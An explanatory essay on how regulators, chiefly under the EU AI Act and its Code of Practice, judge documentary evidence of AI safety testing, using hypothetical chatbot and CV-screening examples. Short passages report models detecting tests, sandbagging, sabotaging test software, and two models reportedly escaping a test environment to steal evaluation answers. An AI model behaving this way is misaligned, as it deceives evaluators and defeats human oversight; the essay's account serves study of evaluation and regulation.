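# What counts as adequate documentary evidence of AI safety testing for regulators

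## What a regulator can learn from test documents

In a safety test of an AI system, testers give the system questions or tasks, record what it does, and look for behaviour that could hurt people. Governments increasingly want proof that companies have done this. The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose duties take effect in stages. Regulators of medical devices and banks had their own testing rules long before it. Most of the authorities enforcing these rules rely on documents. The provider, which is the AI Act's term for the organisation that develops the system and is legally responsible for it, runs the tests or hires someone to run them, then writes up the results. An official reads the write-up and decides whether to believe it.

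That decision is harder than it looks, because the official may never touch the system.

### Why regulators read instead of testing

Staff numbers are the plainest reason. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different jobs. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Either way, a few dozen people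 have to keep up with every leading developer. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Repeating a test takes time, and the provider may change the model in the meantime.

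The AI Act has regulators review documents before they test a system. Article 91 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation it has drawn up (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. A similar order applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act singles out because they can do serious harm, for example in hiring or policing. National authorities get full access to the provider's documents and data sets where their work requires it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, they get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the rules, and only after they have exhausted checks on the provider's own material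 or found them insufficient.

The Commission, too, first used its new powers to ask for information, although it also had the power to test models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know how developers guard their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

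### From the system to the regulator's desk

A hypothetical provider wants to show that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Its testers write 50 requests on each of 20 topics, such as poisons, explosives and stalking. The chatbot refuses 980 of the 1,000 requests. The provider reports a refusal rate of 98% and tells the regulator in a covering letter that the chatbot is safe for the public. That claim rests on a system version, a test, raw outputs, a score and a report, and something can go wrong with each of them.

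The testers examined one version of the chatbot, with a particular model, standing instructions and filters. If the provider changes any of these, the result may no longer apply, even if the product keeps its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a case from April 2025, when users noticed that GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, had become unusually agreeable. The model's label had not changed, and researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

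Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven published numerical safety results, but none published anything that would let an outsider trace a live answer back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. The name deepseek-chat has stayed in service since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public material, so their finding applies to outsiders and to regulators who don't use their power to demand internal records.

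A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) addresses. For example, a chatbot could refuse every request that looks like a test question but answer the same requests from a customer. Models can also cheat. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. If nobody had noticed, evaluators would have counted the stolen answers as evidence of ability. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels learned of the break-in from a company blog.

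The raw outputs are the chatbot's 1,000 replies. A person, or more often now another model, has to mark each one as a refusal or a failure. Many are arguable, such as when the chatbot says it cannot help but then names the poison anyway. Testers may also leave out cases, perhaps for good reasons such as a crash. *The Evaluation Differential* lists excluded cases among the things a report should record, to guard against selective reporting. Even complete transcripts would be misleading if a model had sabotaged the testing software, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the concern that a model a company already uses internally may be in a position to do this.

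Scoring reduces the 1,000 replies to one number and loses most of the detail. A score of 98% means 20 failures, which could be one in each topic, a rate of 2% everywhere. They could also all be about poisons, in which case the chatbot answered 20 of the 50 poison requests, or 40%. A regulator who worries about poisoning cannot tell from the score which of these happened. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a worked demonstration to show that an average can stay stable while losing the item-by-item differences that a later claim depends on.

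The public usually sees a model report, also called a model card or system card, in which the developer describes its safety testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for such reports, describes some practices found in them. Some reports say that a model scored above the human average without specifying which humans it was compared with. Some give results only for the model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Our fictional provider may have done this. If a filter produced most of the 980 refusals, the reader learns little about what the model does when the filter fails.

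The biggest inference is in the covering letter, which goes from 980 refusals to "safe for the public". Reynolds describes a real case from legal research, where companies advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A claim can also go wrong when each piece of evidence for it is sound. Reynolds writes this as

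$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence for an inference $C$ is good enough for its stated use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ means drawing one inference and then the other from its result. So good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the two combined. Suppose the provider has a second study, in which human moderators caught nine dangerous replies out of ten. Multiplying the 2% of dangerous requests that get through by the tenth that moderators miss may understate the risk. It implies that only 0.2% of dangerous requests end in a dangerous reply that nobody catches, but the replies that get past the chatbot's own safeguards may be the subtle ones, which moderators miss more often. According to Reynolds, the two studies have to match in object, population, conditions, outcome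 and period, or someone has to supply separate evidence that justifies combining them despite the differences.

As a remedy, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes printing the original claim next to a narrower one that the evidence supports. Here, the narrower claim might be that the March version, with its filter on, refused 980 of 1,000 single requests in English, which is much less impressive but could be more useful to a regulator.

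### Evidence of procedure and evidence of behaviour

A file usually contains more than scores. A signed log showing that five outside testers spent two weeks attacking the chatbot before release is process evidence, because it shows that the provider carried out a procedure. The count of 20 dangerous replies in 1,000 is outcome evidence, a measurement of how the system behaves. The two are easy to confuse, but even an accurate log doesn't show that the testers were competent.

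*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes gaps in outcome evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers counter that test scores alone cannot justify deployment where a system could cause severe harm. Unless the company controls changes and reruns its tests after each one, the results for one version guarantee nothing about the next. Scores also don't show whether the company will keep up its oversight or resist commercial pressure to weaken it. This seems right, and it gives a regulator reason to want procedural documents as well, though they can't replace measurements.

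People often use the terms validation, audit and assurance loosely. Validation means checking that a system or model works for its intended use. An audit is an examination of a system, or the records about it, against stated criteria, ideally by someone who had no part in making either. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true. A provider can pay for validation and an audit, but whether they give a regulator assurance depends on their quality. For example, an auditor who checks only that the provider followed its testing procedure may give a clean report on a chatbot that tells users how to make poison.

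The word "validation" can be misleading. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* mentions "training, validation and testing data sets", using "validation" in the machine-learning sense, for data that developers use to tune a model while they build it. A provider can have a large validation data set and no evidence that the product works in a hospital.

### Three ways to regulate safety

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation, which apply at different stages of a firm's work. Technology-based rules govern how the firm acts. A government that wants cars to stop in time could, for example, prescribe the brakes, down to the type of disc. Performance-based rules govern the result, so the government would set a maximum stopping distance and leave the brakes to the manufacturer. Management-based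 rules govern how the firm plans. Under these, the manufacturer would have to work out how its brakes might fail, plan against that, and keep records.

They argue that prescribing a design works when firms are similar and their technology is stable, and that setting a performance level works when the government can measure results at reasonable cost. When neither condition holds, the theoretical case for making firms do the planning is strong, because firms usually know more about their own hazards than officials do.

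Food safety is one example. American inspectors used to check carcasses by look and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points where they can control them, set their own limit for each point, and record whether they stay within it. Inspectors may read each plant's plan and all its records, and may take their own samples.

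Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI products differ too much from one another, and change too fast, for uniform design rules. For example, banning race as an input won't stop a model from discriminating if it can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Performance levels are also hard to set, because harmful outputs can be too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They point to Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to continuously identify and manage risks. (According to the European Commission, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.) The technical file, the set of documents in which a provider shows that its system meets those rules, is part of the same approach.

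However, the Act also bans some uses outright and sets some requirements for training data. Coglianese and Crum also accept that performance tests still make sense for narrow tools. An AI-assisted braking system can be tested for stopping distance like any other brakes, but a general chatbot has no equivalent measure.

Regulators turn to management-based rules when they cannot easily measure results, so they also cannot easily tell whether the planning these rules require did any good. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits as potential ones that depend on firms taking the public goal seriously in their plans and then carrying the plans out. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, as they described it in 2003, required firms to write plans for using less of them but did not require them to follow the plans. Finding out whether such rules have made products safer would take evidence from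 the industries subject to them. A more immediate consequence for an official reviewing an AI firm's file is that the firm chose much of what is in it.

### Three questions for any file

A regulator can use test documents to check whether the provider carried out the test as described. For the chatbot, this means finding out which version the testers used, whether its filter was on, what the 1,000 replies looked like, who marked them and which cases are missing from the results.

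A test report may be accurate in every line and still be a poor basis for calling a system safe. Whether a 98% pass rate on 1,000 tests supports that claim depends on what the 20 failures were and whether more determined testers would have found 200.

A regulator can check whether the claim covers the actual use. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, starts from the observation that people deploy a system, not a bare model. The consequences of a failure depend on what the system is allowed to do, what stands between the failure and a person, and how long the evidence stays true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use. For example, a pharmacy chain might put the chatbot on its website and connect it to customers' prescriptions. Those customers would mostly ask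 how many tablets they can take, whereas the provider's 1,000 requests came from testers posing as people such as poisoners, bomb-makers and stalkers.

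## Assembling the EU technical file for a high-risk AI system

The AI Act lists what the technical file for a high-risk system must contain, so the provider has less choice about what to include. High-risk systems are either AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and medical devices (Annex I), or stand-alone systems for sensitive uses (Annex III). According to the law firm Cooley, these uses include employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models have separate rules.

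A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose a company of 40 people sells employers a tool that scores how well each applicant's CV matches the job advertisement and shortlists the best-scoring fifth. The employer's recruiter reads only the shortlist.

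### Setting thresholds before the test

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against them, and revise its evaluation as data come in after sale. An obvious risk with the CV tool is that it marks down people who took time off to raise children. An employer might also misuse the scores to decide which existing staff to lay off.

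The provider should remove a risk through design where technically feasible, control any risk that remains, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk left after these measures has to be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this or by what standard, so in practice the provider decides first and an authority may disagree later.

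Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric is the quantity the testers measure, and a threshold is the value it has to reach. The article does not explain "probabilistic", but the natural reading is that the thresholds are rates, since these systems always make some errors. The CV company might write down two of them before it runs anything:

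- The tool must shortlist at least 85% of the applicants whom a panel of recruiters rated as well suited to the job.
- It must shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men, and applicants over 55 at no less than 90% of the rate for younger ones.

Setting thresholds before testing stops the provider from seeing its results and then placing the thresholds just below them. However, Article 9 doesn't require the provider to file its thresholds with anyone, so an inspector checking whether they were set before testing must rely mainly on the provider's own dates.

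A guide to the technical file from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), shows how a risk can shape a threshold. In its example, a hypothetical provider builds a system that awards public aid to families. The provider decides that refusing an entitled family is the error to avoid, so it accepts slightly more wrong approvals and records the trade-off and its reasons. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the EU had amended the Act.

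### Accuracy and a routine for testing

*Article 15* of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life but does not specify how accurate a system must be. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so customers can compare them with their own experience.

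Robustness means that the system copes with errors and faults. For example, the same CV should get about the same score as a PDF and as a Word document. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attempts to manipulate the output, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in white text that tells the tool to award full marks. If the tool keeps learning after sale, the provider also has to guard against feedback loops, which could arise if the tool learned from hiring decisions and so only learned about people it had shortlisted.

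*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, and it is hard to imagine a test result that could prove this.

The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures. The European Commission's text of *Article 17* lists what the system must cover, including how and how often the provider will test before, during and after development, how it keeps records, and which managers and staff are responsible for what. Providers may scale the system to their size, and banks can meet most of the requirements through the governance rules they already follow.

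Most of this is process evidence, but an inspector can still check it against the company's logs. If the CV company's procedure calls for a new discrimination test every six months and its logs contain only one in two years, the company has not followed its own procedure.

### What goes into the file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical file before sale, keep it up to date, and write it clearly enough for authorities to assess the system from it. *Annex IV*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the minimum contents, starting with a general description that names the system's purpose and version. The provider then explains how it built and tested the system, what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is for the specific groups of people it will be used on, and why the chosen metrics suit it. The file also includes the risk management description,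 a record of changes, the standards applied, the signed declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Smaller companies may give this information on a simplified form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and extended this option to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 staff that also stay under a financial ceiling, so the CV company easily qualifies.

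The company has 40 people, so it probably rents a language model from a larger firm instead of training one. AESIA recommends that the file give the version of any such model, refer to its documentation and describe any changes the provider made to it. Under the amended Article 25, the two firms must also agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. This matters for the test evidence because a supplier can replace the model without changing its name, as DeepSeek did.

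### The test evidence, phrase by phrase

Most of the test evidence comes under point 2(g) of Annex IV, which is a single long sentence.

It starts with "the validation and testing procedures used". AESIA warns providers not to test only the model. It also wants to see tests of the individual software parts (with the percentage of the code covered), of how the parts work together, and of the interface. This is good advice for a CV tool. If the component that reads PDFs drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, part of the applicant's history is lost, and evaluating the model alone would not reveal the error.

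The provider then gives "information about the validation and testing data used and their main characteristics". AESIA suggests describing the variables, the size of the data set, how the provider split it, and every change to it since. Point 2(g) doesn't define "main characteristics". For CVs, these would surely include the kinds of job, the countries and years the applications came from, and who decided which applicants were suitable.

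The next item is the "metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements". AESIA asks providers to explain why they chose each metric and to state the range they set for it. Elsewhere it asks for minimum acceptable values, but it leaves those values to the provider. The reasons deserve a close look because a tool can score well on a metric and still be biased. Suppose the CV tool agrees with past hiring decisions 92% of the time. If the managers who made those decisions undervalued women, a tool that copied their decisions perfectly would score 100%.

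The provider must also cover "potentially discriminatory impacts". AESIA lists several measures the provider could use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 30% of the younger applicants in a test and 20% of the older ones meet the job's requirements, and the tool shortlists exactly those people. The tool is perfect on a measure that compares how often qualified people in each group are shortlisted, but it favours younger applicants on one that compares overall shortlisting rates, because older applicants are shortlisted only two-thirds as often. AESIA doesn't prescribe either measure, so the provider can pick the one on which its tool looks better, as long as it can justify the choice.

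The file must contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". On a plain reading, "all" means the provider can't file only its good reports. It could still decide not to write up a test that went badly, and then only the log would show that the test took place. It is unclear whether the logs must be signed too, and the wording doesn't prevent the "responsible persons" from being the engineers who built the system.

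AESIA's minimum for each test record is the date, the data and system versions, the results and the signature. An inspector can use these to match a report to the product on sale. The minimum does not include the settings, the cases that testers left out or who marked the answers.

The sentence also extends these duties to "pre-determined changes", meaning updates the provider planned in advance. AESIA recommends comparing validation results before and after each change. In its own worked example, an insurer and a bank complain that a tool for deciding staff promotions is too slow, so the provider rebuilds parts of it to run calculations in parallel. The sample update sheet records the new software libraries, the altered interface and a new check on processing time, but it includes no comparison of who gets promoted before and after the change.

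None of these phrases specifies a passing score, a minimum sample size or a test that every provider has to run. A reasonable argument for this is that the same annex has to cover exam software, border control and toys, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for all of them. But it also means that a provider can satisfy all of point 2(g) by carefully documenting a weak test.

### A file for the CV tool

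The CV company's test documents might look like this:

- A test plan with the two thresholds and the reasons for them, dated before the first test.
- A description of the test data, which are 3,000 past applications to five employers, each rated by three recruiters.
- Results of the software tests, including whether the tool reads unusual CV layouts correctly.
- An accuracy report showing what share of the well-suited applicants the tool shortlisted.
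- A discrimination report comparing shortlisting rates by sex and age.
- A robustness and security report covering reformatted CVs and hidden instructions.
- Logs with the score of every CV, the date and the version of the tool.
- Repeat tests for each update.

The person responsible for each test has signed and dated the report. According to the discrimination report, the tool shortlisted 18.3% of applicants over 55 and 20.0% of the rest. The rate for older applicants is about 92% of the rate for younger ones, which is above the 90% threshold, so the report records a pass.

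An inspector should ask how many older applicants there were. The logs show 60, of whom the tool shortlisted 11. If it had shortlisted 10, the rate would have been 16.7% and the tool would have failed. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 30%, so the company has shown very little about whether the tool treats older applicants much worse than younger ones or rather better. If it had tested 600 older applicants and found the same rate, the range would have narrowed to roughly 15% to 22%, which still includes failing rates.

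The inspector can't cite a rule that makes 60 too few, so they have to argue from vaguer wording, such as the duty to draw up a file that demonstrates compliance or to set thresholds appropriate to the tool's purpose. A company with a good lawyer could contest that argument.

The report also omits ethnicity and disability. The company may reply that CVs seldom mention them. Under the Digital Omnibus, providers may exceptionally process such sensitive personal data, but only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. If the company says it doesn't have the data, the inspector can therefore ask what it tried.

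Under Article 18, the company must keep the file, its quality management documents and its declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after it puts the tool on the market. Each EU country sets its own rules for keeping the documents available if the provider goes bankrupt before the ten years are up. In one of AESIA's examples, a start-up keeps its file on an internal wiki, backs it up to the cloud, and deposits the access details for the backup with a notary for the full ten years.

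### Who checks the file before sale

Every high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Who carries it out depends on the system.

The CV company does its own assessment, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its file against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. All stand-alone high-risk systems outside biometrics follow this procedure.

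Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces from a distance, may need a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, it can choose internal control instead, but if no such standards exist, it generally has to use a notified body. The Omnibus confirms that biometrics is currently the only part of Annex III in which notified bodies have a role. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's own procedure, so an AI medical device goes through the assessment for medical devices.

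Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, and gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its work requires it. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate ones itself, "as appropriate". It can get access to the trained model, but only on a reasoned request and after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.

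If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The provider must then report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body carries out periodic audits, in which it may retest the system. A notified body that did its job would have noticed the 60 older applicants and asked for more.

No notified body will see the CV company's file. The company signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and starts selling the system. The first outsider to read the discrimination report may be an official investigating a rejected applicant's complaint several years later, after the system has processed many thousands of CVs.

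### What harmonised standards would add

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into concrete steps. Their main advantage for a provider is the presumption of conformity. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that for prEN 18286, the draft standard on quality management, the presumption depends on complying with the mandatory clauses, which contain the word "shall".

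Following a standard is voluntary. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that doesn't follow one must describe in detail how it met the requirements.

The standards are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives their status on 10 July 2026:

| Subject of the standard | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in the formal vote, publication expected that summer |
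| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, taxonomy | In public consultation until July or August |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review |
| Bias, data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

Publication alone does not create the presumption, because the Commission must still process each standard before it has legal effect.

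The quality management standard was furthest ahead, and it is mostly about process. The German technical association VDE describes it as a structured, auditable framework that makes top management responsible and requires controls on verification, validation and changes. A company could follow it and still not know whether a sample of 60 older applicants is enough. The drafts on bias and data quality sound more relevant to that question, but in July they had not yet reached public consultation. Even the final versions probably won't set a sample size for CV screening, because they are written for every kind of high-risk system.

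### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The Digital Omnibus postponed all these duties. For stand-alone systems such as the CV tool, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first old deadline.

The official reason for the delay is that standards and guidance were late, and EU countries were slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. According to the regulation, keeping the old date would have risked a significant increase in costs for companies. The Commission had first proposed a flexible start, six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the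 Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will start then even if the standards are late again.

This explanation is stronger for face recognition than for the CV tool. Without standards, a provider of face recognition would have needed a notified body while the system for appointing them was behind schedule. The CV company doesn't need a notified body. Annex IV has been public since 2024, AESIA's guide explains it line by line, and the Act provides for companies that have no standard to follow. The company could have tested its tool on more people over 55.

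The delay will leave applicants without these protections for another 16 months, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's aim of easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection".

The treatment of older systems makes the objection more serious. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This rewards companies that launch early. It may also discourage them from redesigning a flawed product, because a significant change triggers all the requirements at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private employers' CV tools have no such deadline. If the CV company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool for years without a technical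 file, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 needs a complete one.

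## Reporting on the most capable general-purpose models

The company that supplies the language model inside a CV tool has its own duties, most of which already apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have covered new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

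### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers general-purpose models of every size. Providers must write and update technical documentation on how they trained and tested their models and what their evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build products on their models what the models can and cannot do. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose a systemic risk.

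Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Article 55 gives providers of such models extra duties. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses and documenting the attempts. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft.

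The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's guidance on Article 55 said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. A safety unit of about 40 people can probably read reports from 15 companies with some care, but not reports on several hundred models.

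Neither article says which tests a provider must run or what score is good enough.

### A voluntary code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's request, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for providers of any general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models pose a systemic risk.

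Providers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. Signing makes it simpler to show compliance, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider stronger support, because it creates a presumption of conformity. The AI Office could accept that a provider followed every measure in the Code and still find that it had failed to assess a serious risk.

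The Code calls for at least five random samples of a model's answers from each relevant test. The Act contains no such rule, so a company that has not signed the Code breaks no law merely by sending fewer. A signatory has promised the samples as part of how it meets Article 55, so leaving them out gives the AI Office a reason to ask how else it complies.

By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has not committed to producing a Model Report.

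### The reasons for release

The Model Report is the safety and security report that a signatory gives the AI Office for a model with systemic risk. Before writing one, the company must adopt a general framework that sets out levels of risk, which the Code calls tiers, and says what protection each level requires. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
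- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale
- loss of human control over the model

The company defines the tiers itself and has to justify them. Like the CV company when it set its thresholds, it decides how much risk is acceptable before the regulator sees anything.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it has allowed. The company must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which may be the most useful requirement.

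A developer might argue that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the model is poor at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The developer could write that this argument fails if the model ever solves more than 30% of the problems in a particular troubleshooting test, or if it gains access to specialised biology software. An official could check both conditions a year later. But the developer could instead write that the argument fails "if capabilities increase materially", which would be almost impossible to check. Measure 7.2 doesn't rule out such vague wording, so the AI Office would have to press for more specific conditions.

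The report must also describe the model and its versions. Under Measure 7.1, it includes the principles the developer wants the model to follow, the topics on which the model should refuse to help, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

### The evidence behind the reasons

Measure 7.3 is the part of the Code that deals most directly with test evidence. It asks for all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, so a company can't keep back a bad result on the ground that a better one covers the same subject. It also asks for information that summaries often omit. A public system card from an imaginary developer makes the difference easier to see. On biological risk, the card contains only two sentences:

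"Our model answered 61% of questions correctly in a virology troubleshooting test, compared with 45% for human experts. With our safeguards in place, we judge the risk acceptable."

| What Measure 7.3 asks for | What the imaginary card gives |
|---|---|
| All relevant results | One result, with no indication of how many other tests the company ran |
| How the testers ran the test, and its tasks | Only the subject of the test |
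| How they scored the answers | Nothing |
| How they elicited the model's abilities | Nothing |
| Comparisons with humans, other versions and other test settings | A human score, without saying who the experts were |
| The risk with safeguards on, compared with the model fully elicited | A judgement about the risk with safeguards on |
| At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant test | None |
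| The access and resources that the testers had | Nothing |
| All safety measures, how they meet the Code, and their limitations | That safeguards exist |

Real system cards are usually much more detailed, and some are over a hundred pages long, but a reader can ask the same nine questions about any of them. Developers have a good reason to leave some of the answers out of a public document. For example, a transcript in which a model fixes a virology experiment could help someone who intends harm, but the developer can give it to the AI Office confidentially.

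Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. Comparing the fully elicited model with the safeguarded one shows how much of the protection depends on the filters. If the virology score falls from 61% to 3% when the filters are on, nearly all the protection comes from them, and the AI Office should want to know how hard they are to defeat.

The five samples must be random, so the company can't pick its five most reassuring transcripts. It must also include any other transcripts that materially help in understanding a risk. A regulator can spot a badly designed test or scoring rule from five samples, but can't learn much from them about how often a rare failure occurs. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, though the company still draws them.

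Measure 7.3 also requires the company to describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans.

Very little of this has to become public. Under Measure 10.2, signatories need to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company may remove commercially sensitive information. EU confidentiality rules protect what the company sends to the AI Office. Outsiders can read system cards and any published summaries, but they can't tell whether a company's full Model Report includes the samples.

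### What counts as a good test

Unlike Annex IV, the Code sets standards for the tests themselves. Its Appendix 3 begins with three that come from ordinary science.

Internal validity means that a result is accurate under the test conditions. A company can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and a close reading of the transcripts, and by keeping the test questions out of the training data. External validity means that the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test, so the company might document, for example, how its simulated laboratory differs from a real one. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The company can demonstrate this by having an independent group repeat the test or by giving the AI Office the materials to repeat it.

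These methods are examples, so the Code still doesn't set a minimum sample size. But the CV company's test on 60 older applicants would be much harder to defend under Appendix 3 than under Annex IV, because the AI Office could point to a written standard of scientific rigour that mentions sample size.

The elicitation standard is more specific. Testers must at least match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model the tools it would have in expected use. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

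$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

or 87%. A report that says the model "failed the task" could be accurate about the tester's one attempt and badly wrong about the danger. Testers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The Code suggests adjusting the model's tools and computing time, rewording the prompts, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task.

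If a company relies on its safeguards to call a risk acceptable, it has to test the safeguards too, including against people trying to break them.

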